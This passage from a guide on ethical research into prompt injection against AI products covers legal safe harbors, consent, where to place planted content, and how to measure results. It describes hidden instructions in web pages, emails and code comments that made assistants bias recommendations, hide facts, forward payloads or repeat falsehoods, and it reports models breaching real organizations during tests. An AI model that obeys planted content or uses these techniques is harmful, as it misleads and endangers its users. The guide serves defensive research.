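Since February 2023, Belgian law has provided a defense for people who look for vulnerabilities without asking the owner first. The conditions are now in the act of April 26, 2024, which implements the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. Researchers must not intend fraud or harm, and must do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm the vulnerability. They must send a short notice to the owner and to the national authority, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, within 24 hours of discovery, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish without the authority's consent.

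Belgium's protection is much firmer than the American policy because it comes from a statute and doesn't depend on a prosecutor's discretion, but it suits tests of AI products less well. It covers research on systems in Belgium, so a researcher in Brussels who tests a summarizer hosted by an American company can't count on it. The deadlines are also hard to apply when a payload works on only some runs. It isn't obvious which run was the discovery, and 24 hours may pass before the researcher can tell a weakness from a fluke. It is sensible to send the short notice early and correct it later.

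### Safe harbors written for AI research

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized, would not bring a CFAA or section 1201 claim over it, and would waive any of its own terms that forbid it. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would take steps to make it known that they had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, would offer an appeal when it did, and would reinstate people it had wrongly suspended. Both would cover research into any behavior that the usage policy prohibits, so testing for false summaries could qualify as well as testing for data leaks. In return, researchers would test only what is in scope, report promptly, and respect an agreed embargo.

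More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Companies have taken partial steps. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, report that after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Cohere permits stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API but makes no explicit legal promise. Anthropic opened its bounty for universal jailbreaks, but this is little help to someone testing planted content. The brief concludes that no major developer offers comprehensive protection, and argues that governments should require it if companies won't provide it voluntarily.

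HackerOne (2026) turned the idea into standard wording that any customer can adopt. A company that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on January 20, 2026, commits to treat such research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms, and support researchers if third parties pursue them. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith or withdraw protection retroactively. Adoption doesn't change a program's scope, so a bounty that excludes an AI product still excludes it. New programs get HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but a company has to choose the AI version. Neither the announcement nor CyberScoop's report named a company that had adopted it. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic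 has adopted the AI safe harbor. Researchers can check whether a program has adopted it by looking for the badge on the program's page.

The main objection to a safe harbor is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Supporters reply that protection depends on conduct rather than identity, so anyone who breaks the rules loses it when a court or the company examines what they did. That answer works for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees hostile traffic has to decide at once whether to cut it off. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofit bodies vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse under their access keys. They concede that this could bring back the favoritism they criticize if companies choose only a few friendly partners. Vetting would also do little for the amateurs whom the disclosure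 standard deliberately includes.

A company also can't promise immunity from criminal prosecution, because it has no authority to grant it. HackerOne's version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it doesn't bind another firm whose model the product runs on, or the owner of the forum where the researcher plans to plant the test content.

### People who never agreed to take part

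When an assistant answers someone's question from a test page, that person becomes part of an experiment without knowing it. The researcher usually can't identify them, and so can't ask for their consent beforehand or correct the error afterwards. Technical measures can keep most of the public away from a test page, but researchers should choose its content assuming those measures will fail. An invented fact about an invented company is therefore a safer choice than an invented dose for a real medicine, which could seriously harm a stranger who reads it.

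Exposed data calls for a stricter rule. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers commit never to access other people's data intentionally and, if a weakness exposes some anyway, to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. This may mean giving up the most persuasive evidence, but that is justified because a disclosure of real records can't be undone. Tests on email need particular care because, even if researchers are willing to risk their own inboxes, most of the messages came from other people, who haven't agreed to that risk. Using a new mailbox filled with invented messages avoids the problem.

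Permission to post on a site that hosts other people's content, such as a forum, wiki or code repository, does not include the owner's permission to experiment there. Moderators spend time judging planted text that is visible, and members may rely on it. If the text is hidden, the owner is unknowingly serving instructions aimed at visitors' software. In both cases, a volunteer may have to clean up.

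### The Linux patches

The best-known test of this kind involved human reviewers and no language model. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, wanted to know whether an attacker could add vulnerabilities to open-source software through patches that looked like small improvements, which they called hypocrite commits. In August 2020 they sent such patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from email accounts that hid who they were. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper on the work, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, for 2021.

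The researchers said in their defense that as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, they pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct version, so no faulty code from the experiment entered the kernel. They said they were studying the review process, not individuals, and collected no personal information. The university's ethics board agreed that this was not human research, although the researchers had not asked it before they began. They also argued that they couldn't have sought permission, because maintainers who expected bad patches would have looked for them.

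The maintainers believed they were being experimented on. In April 2021, after another member of the group sent patches that looked worthless, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation asked the university to identify every flawed patch and withdraw the paper. Wu and Lu apologized for not consulting the community and withdrew the paper. Volunteers then had to recheck the university's past work. In May, the kernel's Technical Advisory Board reported that reviewers had checked 435 contributions and found the great majority sound, but 39 needed correcting.

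The need for surprise is the only strong argument in the defense, but it doesn't justify asking nobody. Security firms routinely test a company's staff without warning them, with the consent of someone entitled to give it. Wu and Lu could have agreed a procedure with the project's leaders without telling the individual reviewers. The leaders might have refused, which would have ended the study in that form. The claim that no faulty code got in may be true, but most of the harm was the loss of reviewers' time and of their trust in later contributors from the same university. The kernel's guidelines for researchers now require anyone doing active research on developers' behavior to get the explicit agreement of the developers involved.

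Planted content is a close parallel. When a researcher hides a marker in a stranger's repository to see whether a coding assistant picks it up, the maintainers have to review the change and later wonder what else that contributor sent, even though the assistant is the target. Testing the same assistant on a copy of the repository under the researcher's own account would avoid this.

### Ethics boards and conferences

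US federal rules help explain the Minnesota board's answer, which looked odd to the maintainers. The rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A board may decide that a study of a process falls outside this definition, even when people do all the work in the process. A board can also waive consent for research that falls within it, if the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. It should then require researchers to inform participants afterwards where appropriate. Tests on a researcher's own accounts with invented data seldom raise the issue, but a public test page might, particularly if its server records visitors' IP addresses.

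Security conferences ask for more than a letter from an ethics board. The IEEE symposium expects authors whose experiments could involve human subjects to disclose what their ethics board decided and explain how they protected the people affected. Its reviewers can refer an ethically doubtful paper to a research ethics committee. USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required an ethics discussion in every submission since its 2025 edition, including papers with no human subjects in the legal sense. Many in the field take their principles from the Menlo Report, a 2012 publication of the US Department of Homeland Security that extends research ethics to people whom computer experiments affect indirectly.

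These rules apply only to people who want to publish at a conference. An independent researcher who posts findings on a blog has no board to consult or reviewer to satisfy. In an afternoon, the researcher can write down who could be affected and how, and ask an uninvolved colleague to read the plan. This produces most of what a conference would ask for.

| Action | Whose permission it needs | What to do without it |
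|---|---|---|
| Have a product summarize your own test page from your own account | The vendor's, through its policy or in writing | Ask first, or test a model you run yourself |
| Make a product leak invented data between two accounts you own | The vendor's | Report the suspected weakness without demonstrating it |
| Plant content in someone else's forum, wiki or repository | The owner's | Build a copy that you control |
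| Test how moderators or maintainers react | Theirs, or that of someone entitled to agree for them, plus an ethics review | Study public records of past decisions |
| Let ordinary users meet a test page | Theirs, which is rarely obtainable | Keep the page away from the public and its content harmless |
| Access a real person's data | That person's and the vendor's | Don't; if it happens by accident, stop, report and delete |

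## Choosing where to place planted content

Where a researcher puts planted content determines who else might come across it and how closely the test resembles the product people use. A copy of the product on a laptop endangers nobody, but it may behave differently from the original. A page in a public search index tests the original, but the product may show its contents to strangers as an answer. It makes sense to begin with the safest setting that could answer the research question and move to a riskier one only to test something the safer one can't.

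| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show | Who else may be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of the product on the researcher's machine | Whether a design is vulnerable, and at which step | Whether the vendor's product is vulnerable | Nobody, if the replica can't reach other systems |
| Local file opened in the real product | Whether the product follows text on a page | Whether it would find the page | Nobody, unless the product can act elsewhere |
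| The researcher's own mailbox or workspace | Whether a message or document can cause a leak or an action | How the assistant copes with years of real mail | Contacts and colleagues the assistant can reach |
| Unlisted page on the researcher's domain | Whether the product fetches the page and passes its text to the model | Whether a search would find it | Anyone who gets the address |
| Indexed page about an invented subject | Whether search, retrieval and answer work together | Whether the page could outrank genuine ones | People who search for that name or a similar one |
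| Post on someone else's platform | Whether an ordinary contributor's text reaches the answer | Whether other platforms would let it through | Moderators, members and their readers |
| Indexed page about a real subject | Whether a falsehood displaces true information | How many people it misled | Anyone who asks about the subject, and the subject itself |

The location of planted content limits who reads it, but not what the product does after reading it. Brave controlled the page it asked Tabstack to summarize, but Tabstack then submitted a form on another site. If a product can send messages, submit forms or load images, every address in the payload should lead to a server or account the researcher owns.

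### On the researcher's own machine

A replica is a small program that follows the same steps as a product, using text the researcher has prepared. For *Not what you've signed up for*, the researchers built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it six tools, including a search engine, a mail program, an address book and a memory. Every tool returned prepared content, and none could contact a real system. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero to make their results repeatable. They built the application before Bing Chat came out and later found that it closely resembled the real products.

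In one test, the mock mail program read a message that contained a payload, looked up the user's contacts and sent the payload on to them. On a real mail service this would have been a worm, an attack that spreads by itself, and nobody could have recalled the copies. The test showed that the model would carry out the whole sequence, but not that a commercial mail assistant would, because vendors add undisclosed defenses. The researchers couldn't test Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to it.

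Simplified tests can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The same team found that instructions hidden in a code comment sometimes changed the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs. Copilot's method for choosing which code to show the model was proprietary, so anyone building a replica would have had to guess it.

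A replica protects outsiders only if it can't reach them. *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations after a misconfiguration left supposedly offline test machines connected to the internet. One of the organizations had a domain with the same name as the fictional target. Before the first run, the researcher should try to reach an outside address from inside the replica. If the replica uses a hosted model, the connection to that model has to stay open, but a firewall can block all others.

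Testers can try planted content on the real product without publishing it by opening it as a local file. In 2023 the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, including a file on the user's own disk. *Not what you've signed up for* put instructions in the comments of such files, so its tests ran against Microsoft's own model and filters. Because only the testers saw the answers, they could safely use real people and organizations. They got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and to dismiss the New York Times as unreliable. They still published no example of a planted accusation against a real person, because they considered the topic too sensitive.

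The two-stage attack, in which one payload sends the model to search for another, would have needed a page in Bing's public index. The team refused to create one and ran the attack on the replica instead. They expected public pages to work too, and pointed to people who had already put instructions for chatbots on their personal websites, but they didn't test this.

Some products run their page fetcher on the vendor's servers, so they can't open a file on the researcher's disk. An uploaded file may go through a different extractor than a web page does, so an injection that works in an upload won't necessarily work on the web.

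### In a mailbox or workspace

To test a mail assistant, the researcher needs two accounts, one to send the planted message and one where the assistant will read it. The message then passes through the vendor's spam filter, permission checks and display code, which it would not do in a replica.

The main limitation of a test mailbox is that it is nearly empty. If it holds ten messages, an assistant that searches the mail will probably find the planted one. In a mailbox with ten years of messages, the assistant has to find the same text among thousands of others. Adding a few hundred invented messages makes the test more realistic, though the mailbox is still not typical.

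A test puts at risk anyone the assistant can reach from the account. If the address book contains real contacts, a test of forwarding may send them the payload. In a company's workspace, the assistant may search documents shared by the whole staff, so a planted file could appear in the assistant's answer to a colleague. A separate workspace with no other members prevents this.

The assistant may also carry planted content from one test into the next. *Not what you've signed up for* describes a test on a replica in which planted content made the model save part of the payload to its memory tool. After the researchers reset the model, it behaved normally until they asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the payload took effect again. A researcher who tests a real assistant with a memory should clear it between runs or start with a new account. Otherwise, a later success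 may come from a message the researcher has already deleted.

### Web pages that outsiders shouldn't find

If a product fetches pages using the vendor's servers, the planted page has to be on the public web. If the researcher gives the product the address, the page doesn't have to be in any search index, so an unlisted page on the researcher's own domain is enough. Site owners have four common ways to keep others away from such a page, but each can also block the system under test.

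| Control | What it does | What still gets through | How it can block the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to fetch certain addresses | Any program that ignores the request | The product's fetcher obeys it and never reads the page |
| noindex | Asks search engines not to list the page | Anyone who has the address | A retrieval system that relies on the index can't find the page |
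| Password | Makes the server refuse visitors who don't have it | Anyone who has the password | The fetcher receives a login form or an error |
| Unguessable address | Makes the page impossible to find by trying likely addresses | Anyone who obtains the link | A search engine has no link to follow to the page |

A robots.txt file sits in a website's top directory, and obeying it is voluntary. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, put a robots.txt file on domains they had bought to study how people download training data. They wanted to keep ordinary crawlers away and expected the dataset downloaders to ignore the file, as those programs generally do. Some AI products treat user-requested fetches differently from routine crawling, so a page may be off limits to a vendor's crawler but open to its summarizer.

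A noindex tag goes in the page's code or in the server's response. A search engine has to fetch the page to see the tag. If robots.txt blocks the page, a crawler that follows the block never reads the tag, and the search engine may still list the page's address without its content if it finds a link elsewhere.

Of the four controls, only a password makes the server check who is requesting the page. This works well for testing a browser assistant that reads the page on the user's screen after the user signs in. A product that fetches the page from its own servers usually can't sign in, so it can't be tested this way.

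An unguessable address contains a long random string, which should come after the domain name because public logs of security certificates can reveal subdomains. The address can still leak if someone shares it or a browser extension reports the pages a user visits. For a summarizer that fetches its own pages, the researcher can reasonably use an unguessable address and a noindex tag, without a password or robots.txt block. Putting the planted content on the page only during test runs reduces the remaining risk.

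If robots.txt blocks the fetcher from the planted page, the marker will be missing even if the product is vulnerable, because the model never received the payload. The output may not reveal that the fetch was blocked. When one attack in *Not what you've signed up for* garbled Bing Chat's search results, the product sometimes guessed an article's topic from the words in its URL or made up a summary. The researcher should therefore check the server's log for the request and choose a URL that gives no hint of the page's content.

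Even a logged request doesn't prove that the model received the text. Genbox's *Experiment*, a live test page on a small developer-tools site, reports from the site's own tests that OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot crawler runs the scripts on a page but its GPTBot crawler doesn't. If a script adds the planted content after the page loads, a visit from GPTBot would appear in the log even though the crawler never received the content.

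### Invented products in a real index

Testers can't use an unlisted page to see what happens when the product has to find the page itself. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, included that step without showing their content to ordinary shoppers. They created 50 dummy pages on spylab.ai, a domain their research group at ETH Zürich controlled. The pages advertised invented cameras and books or carried invented news, and some contained instructions to recommend the page's product above others. The researchers then asked two public search assistants, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations.

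The dummy pages ranked too low for the assistants to find them from a general question, so the researchers asked the assistants to look for the invented products specifically on spylab.ai. This simulated a page that ranked well. The researchers believe they didn't pollute real results, because the pages would appear only when someone explicitly searched that domain. They also made sure that no page portrayed a real product or company as dangerous.

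Bing Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend an invented camera whose page contained planted instructions as a comparable invented camera whose page did not. When neither page had instructions, it always recommended both cameras, so the instructions worked by pushing the competitor out of the answer. The team also tested invented cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without planted instructions and 59.4% of the time with them, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

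Controlling every dummy page let the researchers change one condition at a time. In one experiment, they asked for a recommendation among four invented products and varied how many of the pages carried an attack. A seller always did better by attacking than by staying honest, but when several attacked, all of them appeared less often than if nobody had. In another experiment, one invented news page carried instructions for Bing Copilot to cite only a different invented newspaper. This succeeded at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for attacks that promoted their own page. In 80% of the successes, the answer didn't mention the page with the instructions, so a user would have had no sign of where the bias came from.

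These percentages apply only once the assistant has read the page. The researchers acknowledge that few shoppers would name an obscure domain in their question. To find out whether low-ranking pages reach the model, they asked Bing Copilot about popular search topics from 2023 and looked up the ranking of every page it read. In half of the searches, it read at least one page ranked below tenth, normally beyond the first page of results. This check used only existing pages and put nobody at risk.

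Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024 and published after a 90-day embargo. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and was working on further protections. The success rates came from products running models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which the vendors have since replaced. The experimental design is still useful, but finding out how a current assistant behaves requires running the experiment again.

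A search for an invented subject's name and for matching domains will show whether the name already belongs to someone. Inventing a new kind of object is safer than inventing a camera model, because nobody is likely to ask about a kind of object that doesn't exist. Millions of people ask about cameras, and a change in ranking could bring the page into their results.

### On other people's platforms

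A post on a forum or wiki can reach an assistant without any effort to improve its ranking, because the platform already ranks well. Planting content there is therefore a realistic test of what an attacker could do, but it needs the platform owner's permission and exposes the platform's readers to the planted content.

Researchers can often use existing records instead of planting content. Carlini and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get false statements into the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Wikipedia makes these copies on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied and succeed even if an editor removed the change soon afterwards. Making bad edits and timing how long they lasted would have been the most accurate test, but the researchers considered this unethical and made none. They used 18 months of Wikipedia's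 public edit history to measure how quickly editors had reversed earlier changes.

From this, they estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The method was less accurate than a live test because the researchers had to recognize reversals by certain words in editors' comments and assume that each one undid the edit immediately before it. They also didn't account for Wikipedia's blocks on suspicious users, which would lower the figure. A careful estimate was enough for a report to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

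Nestaas and colleagues ran one live test on a platform they didn't own. They planted instructions in a footnote on their lab's GitHub page, which ranked near the top in searches for the lab. In the instructions, they claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the lab and that other sources, including its official website, couldn't be trusted. Counting only runs in which the model read the page, Perplexity's default model and GPT-4 Omni each repeated the claim in eight of eight runs, and Claude 3 Opus repeated it in seven of seven. Bing Copilot gave an equivalent answer in all five runs.

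This test answered the objection that the attack might work only when the user names the attacker's domain. But the researchers' reason for considering their dummy pages safe doesn't apply to the GitHub page, which ranked high and described a real organization. A prospective student who asked about the lab during the test could have been told that its genuine website was a fake. The harm would have been small and mostly to the lab. A brief test at a quiet time, with the footnote removed immediately afterwards, would have reduced it further.

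### Claims about real people

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested planted content about a real subject, using an ordinary question. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, put himself first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write, and that within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

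Germain described some of his precautions in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He used his own site, and the other people on the list were either invented or colleagues who had agreed to appear. He decided against calling himself the best technology reporter because that was "maybe not ethical". Readers might have acted on a claim about his professional standing, but wrongly believing that he eats hot dogs quickly would do them very little harm.

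As Germain describes it, the article contained a false claim but no instructions to the model. The test is more recent than the ETH experiment, and its questions didn't have to name the website. But we can learn little from it about false claims on familiar subjects, because the assistants could find hardly any other information about hot-dog-eating journalists. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

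After Germain published his result, Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, wrote a rival article that listed herself first, but the assistant she was trying to influence still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and a few blogs had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, the assistants' later answers no longer showed the effect of a single page. A researcher should therefore finish measuring before announcing anything.

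Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly famous for hula-hooping. When the Scientific American host searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers as real, one in Portland and one in Miami. A real officer in either city could easily have the same name. The page was still misleading people after the test had served its purpose, which was a good reason to take it down.

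An indexed page can also affect answers about real subjects it doesn't discuss. Genbox hides seven nonsense markers in different places on its page and tries to make one appear in answers to general questions, such as what indirect prompt injection is. Real people ask those questions, and the test is designed to reach them. The nonsense marker would limit the harm, but a private index containing the same page alongside ordinary ones would be a safer place to start. The site has recorded no results.

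### Dividing a risky test into safer parts

The most dangerous question in the table is whether a falsehood about a real subject would displace the truth for real users. A researcher can often answer most of it without publishing the falsehood. Carlini and colleagues did this for datasets that list image addresses, from which each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and supply different images.

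"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested a poisoning attack in three parts. First, the researchers looked up the prices of expired domains and found that $60 would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images. They then bought six domains for each of ten datasets to see whether people were still downloading the images. Their server logged every image request and answered it with a "not found" message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. Finally, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the target image in 60% of the trials.

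Nobody outside the team received a poisoned image. Visitors to a domain's front page found a notice that explained the study, gave a contact address and offered to return the domain if the previous owner had let it expire by accident. No one wrote to the team. Its ethics board judged the study exempt from review.

A test of a retrieval system can follow the same plan. The researcher publishes an accurate and useful page about the real subject and records how often the assistant retrieves it. Then the researcher adds the falsehood to a private copy and either gives the copy to the same product as a local file or gives it to a replica of the product along with the other pages the assistant had found. If *r* is the share of runs in which the assistant retrieves the accurate page, and *e* is the share of private runs in which the false version changes the answer, then *r* × *e* roughly estimates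 how often the complete attack would succeed. If *r* is 20% and *e* is 50%, the estimate is 10%.

The estimate assumes that the false version would rank as well as the accurate one and that the vendor's filters would treat them alike. Either assumption may be wrong, particularly if the planted content looks like spam. The vendor can test both assumptions on an internal copy of its index after it receives the report.

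## Building the test page and measuring the result

One screenshot of a strange summary proves little. The model might have written the same sentence without the planted content, taken it from an earlier conversation, or quoted the planted content while warning the user about it. Researchers can rule out these explanations only if they prepare for them before the first run.

### Writing the plan

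A plan for a small test fits on one page and contains the question, the exact user request, the result that counts as a success, and the number of runs. For example, a researcher might want to know whether text hidden on a page can add words to a browser assistant's summary. The page describes an invented garden tool, and the hidden text is an instruction to include a meaningless code word. The researcher decides to make the same request 20 times with the hidden text and 20 times without it, and to count a success only when the assistant writes the code word as part of its own summary. If a colleague receives the plan before the first run, readers can later check that nobody changed the criterion to fit the results.

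The wording of the request needs to stay the same across tests because small changes can greatly affect the result. In one test by Nestaas and colleagues, an invented camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time when the planted text closely matched the user's request, and at most 9% of the time otherwise.

Testing several versions of the planted text and reporting only the best result tends to overstate how well that version works. Suppose ten versions each work 10% of the time and the researcher runs each of them 20 times. There is about a 76% chance that the best one will succeed in at least 4 of its 20 runs, which makes it look at least twice as effective as it is. The researcher should choose a version in a pilot, preferably on a replica, and then measure its success rate using only new runs.

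The plan also needs a rule for runs that produce no usable summary. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect injections on web pages, generally excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from its scores. If the marker appears in 6 of 20 runs and another 5 end in an error, the success rate is 30% of all runs but 40% of the usable ones. Reporting every count lets readers calculate either rate.

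### Making pages that differ in one respect

The researcher makes a clean page, then adds the planted text to a copy. Everything else stays the same, including the title, the images and the server. Any consistent difference between the summaries of the two pages should come from the planted text.

The planted page is still longer, and length alone can affect a result. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows this for detectors by testing a crude one that uses only seven numbers about a conversation, such as the length of the text an agent's tools returned. It scored 0.91 to 0.96 on a standard test with unfamiliar applications, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins, which differed from the attacks only by the injected text, and to between 0.59 and 0.65 against look-alikes, which had other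 text of similar length in its place.

A look-alike for a summarizer test is a third page that has an ordinary paragraph in place of the planted one. It is most useful when the planted text is expected to make the summary omit a fact or change its tone, because any extra paragraph might do that. It adds little when the planted text is expected to make a random code word appear in the summary, because no ordinary paragraph would do that.

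The researcher also needs to confirm that the planted text reached the model. Nestaas and colleagues point out that a search assistant may give its model only a short extract from each page. To check, the researcher can put a harmless invented fact beside the planted text on both pages, format it the same way, and ask about it in a separate conversation. If the assistant's answer doesn't include the fact, the model may never have received the planted text either.

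### Choosing a marker

A random string is the simplest marker. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which presents a way to detect whether a provider has trained a model on private documents, uses a new random string for each experiment. A new string can't have come from the model's training or from someone else's test page. If each version of the page has its own string, the researcher can also trace a stray marker to the version it came from.

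Searching the output for the planted string can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes a failed attempt to find injected text by exact matching. The test software had changed the line breaks and added characters, so the search missed every example of one multi-line attack. The researchers instead ran the same step with and without the injection and compared the results. A short, single-line marker of plain letters and digits avoids most of these problems.

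The opposite error is to count an instruction as followed when the model only quoted it. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found string matching unreliable partly for this reason. An assistant might summarize the page correctly, then warn the user that hidden text had asked for a certain code word. A simple search for that word would count the warning as a successful attack.

A tester can avoid the error by asking for a word that the planted text doesn't contain. In an example from the benchmark Peng and colleagues used, the planted text asks which river runs through London, and the marker is "Thames", so a model that only quotes the question won't produce the marker. An ordinary word may appear for other reasons, though, and the clean runs show how often that happens. Asking the model to join two random strings avoids both problems, but the extra step may make the attack fail more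 often.

When the planted content is a false claim with no instruction to obey, testers have to plan how to distinguish a summary that states the claim as true from one that attributes it to the page.

### Running the test

The next table lists the precautions for each run and the mistakes they prevent.

| Precaution | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| An account made for the test, with only invented data in it | Personal history that shapes the answer, and exposure of real data |
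| A new conversation for each run, with memory off | A marker left over from an earlier run |
| A new address for each version of the page | A cached copy of an older version |
| A server log of every request | A run in which the product never fetched the page |
| Clean and planted runs in alternation | A product update that looks like an effect of the planted text |
| A record of the version, date, time, region and settings | Results from different products under one name |
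| The complete output, saved as text with its links | Selective quotation, and details that a screenshot omits |
| A removal date set before the page goes online | People finding the page after the test is over |

Alternation costs nothing, and it means that an update in the middle of the test affects both pages.

Consumer products often show no exact version number, so the date and time of the test may be the best available record. Developers who connect to a model directly can sometimes record more. OpenAI warns them that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it provides a fingerprint that helps track changes in its system, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). If the fingerprint changes during a test, it is safer to analyze the results from before and after the change separately.

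If the server log shows no request during a run, the system may have used a stored copy of the page. Visitors unrelated to the test can also appear in the log, which is a reason to take the page down early. Before removing the page, the researcher should save an exact copy offline, because the vendor may need it and a retest will require it.

### Reading the outputs

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 13 models on 100 planted instructions from real websites. The researchers presented each page to every model in four formats and asked for a summary, which produced 5,200 outputs. They checked each output by hand for whether the model had followed the instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out. In six cases the model did both, which a scoring sheet with only one column would not have shown. One model, for example, switched to German as the page demanded while recognizing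 the instruction as malicious.

Models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6% of the total. The rate was 3.9% when they received plain text and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The raw format also caused errors in 25.8% of runs, compared with 0.7% for plain text, because many of the inputs were too long for the model. Counting a failure to produce a summary as resistance to the instruction makes the raw format look safer than it is, so errors need their own category.

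Each combination of page, format and model ran only once. The results therefore give an average over many instructions, but they can't show whether a particular instruction works occasionally or just worked by luck.

Reading 5,200 outputs takes a team, and some researchers use other models as judges instead. Peng and colleagues searched the outputs for the marker, then questioned two models three times each about every match. They counted a success only if all six answers were yes. To check the method, they read 300 outputs themselves and agreed with every label, including all 33 successes. Requiring unanimity reduces false alarms but can miss a real success if a single answer is no. With only 40 outputs, the researcher can read them all, ideally after a colleague has removed any indication of which page each came from.

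### Forcepoint's email experiment

In 2026, the security company Forcepoint used much of this procedure to test an email summarizer. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes the system, which his team built for the test. A Microsoft Outlook add-in sent each message to a script, which joined the headers and body into a single prompt and passed it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with a brief instruction to summarize. The mailbox was in a throwaway Microsoft workspace and contained invented data.

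The team wrote two emails that looked almost identical to a reader. One also contained 472 characters of invisible text, in addition to the 537 on display. The hidden text gave false details and told the summarizer not to mention it. Before running each email ten times, the team decided which four outcomes to count:

| Outcome | Clean email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|
| Summary gives the false amount, over five times the real one | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
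| Summary gives the false date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summary names the person in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Summary gives the deadline in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last two outcomes are useful because a search for planted details would have missed the omissions. These summaries contained only the false amount, and none mentioned the hidden text. A summary containing both amounts might have made the reader suspicious. All four rows come from the same 20 summaries, so they aren't separate confirmations.

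The main limit is that the system had none of the recommended safeguards, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build such a summarizer. The test showed that the attack works without those safeguards, but it didn't measure how any deployed product would respond. ReversingLabs, another security company, published an account saying that Gibney claimed reliable success "in production conditions", but his own post doesn't support that. Steve Wilson of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, quoted in the same account, more fairly called the work "a good educational demonstration".

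Gibney also acknowledges that the altered email combined invisible text with an instruction, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either. Two more emails could have been used to test them separately, one with the instruction in visible text and another with the false details hidden but no instruction.

The ten runs provide less evidence than they appear to, because the team set the model's temperature to zero, which left the outputs little chance to differ. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a separate test in which researchers sent each of several prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times at that setting. The outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Running one email ten times on Haiku may therefore be close to running it once. Testing ten different emails would have shown more about how widely the attack works.

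Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the calculations. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Someone testing a finished product usually can't change the temperature anyway, and the vendor's setting is what matters to users.

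### Calculating how often the attack works

Suppose the marker appeared in 6 of the 20 planted runs of the garden-tool page test and in none of the 20 clean ones. These figures are invented, but small tests often produce similar results.

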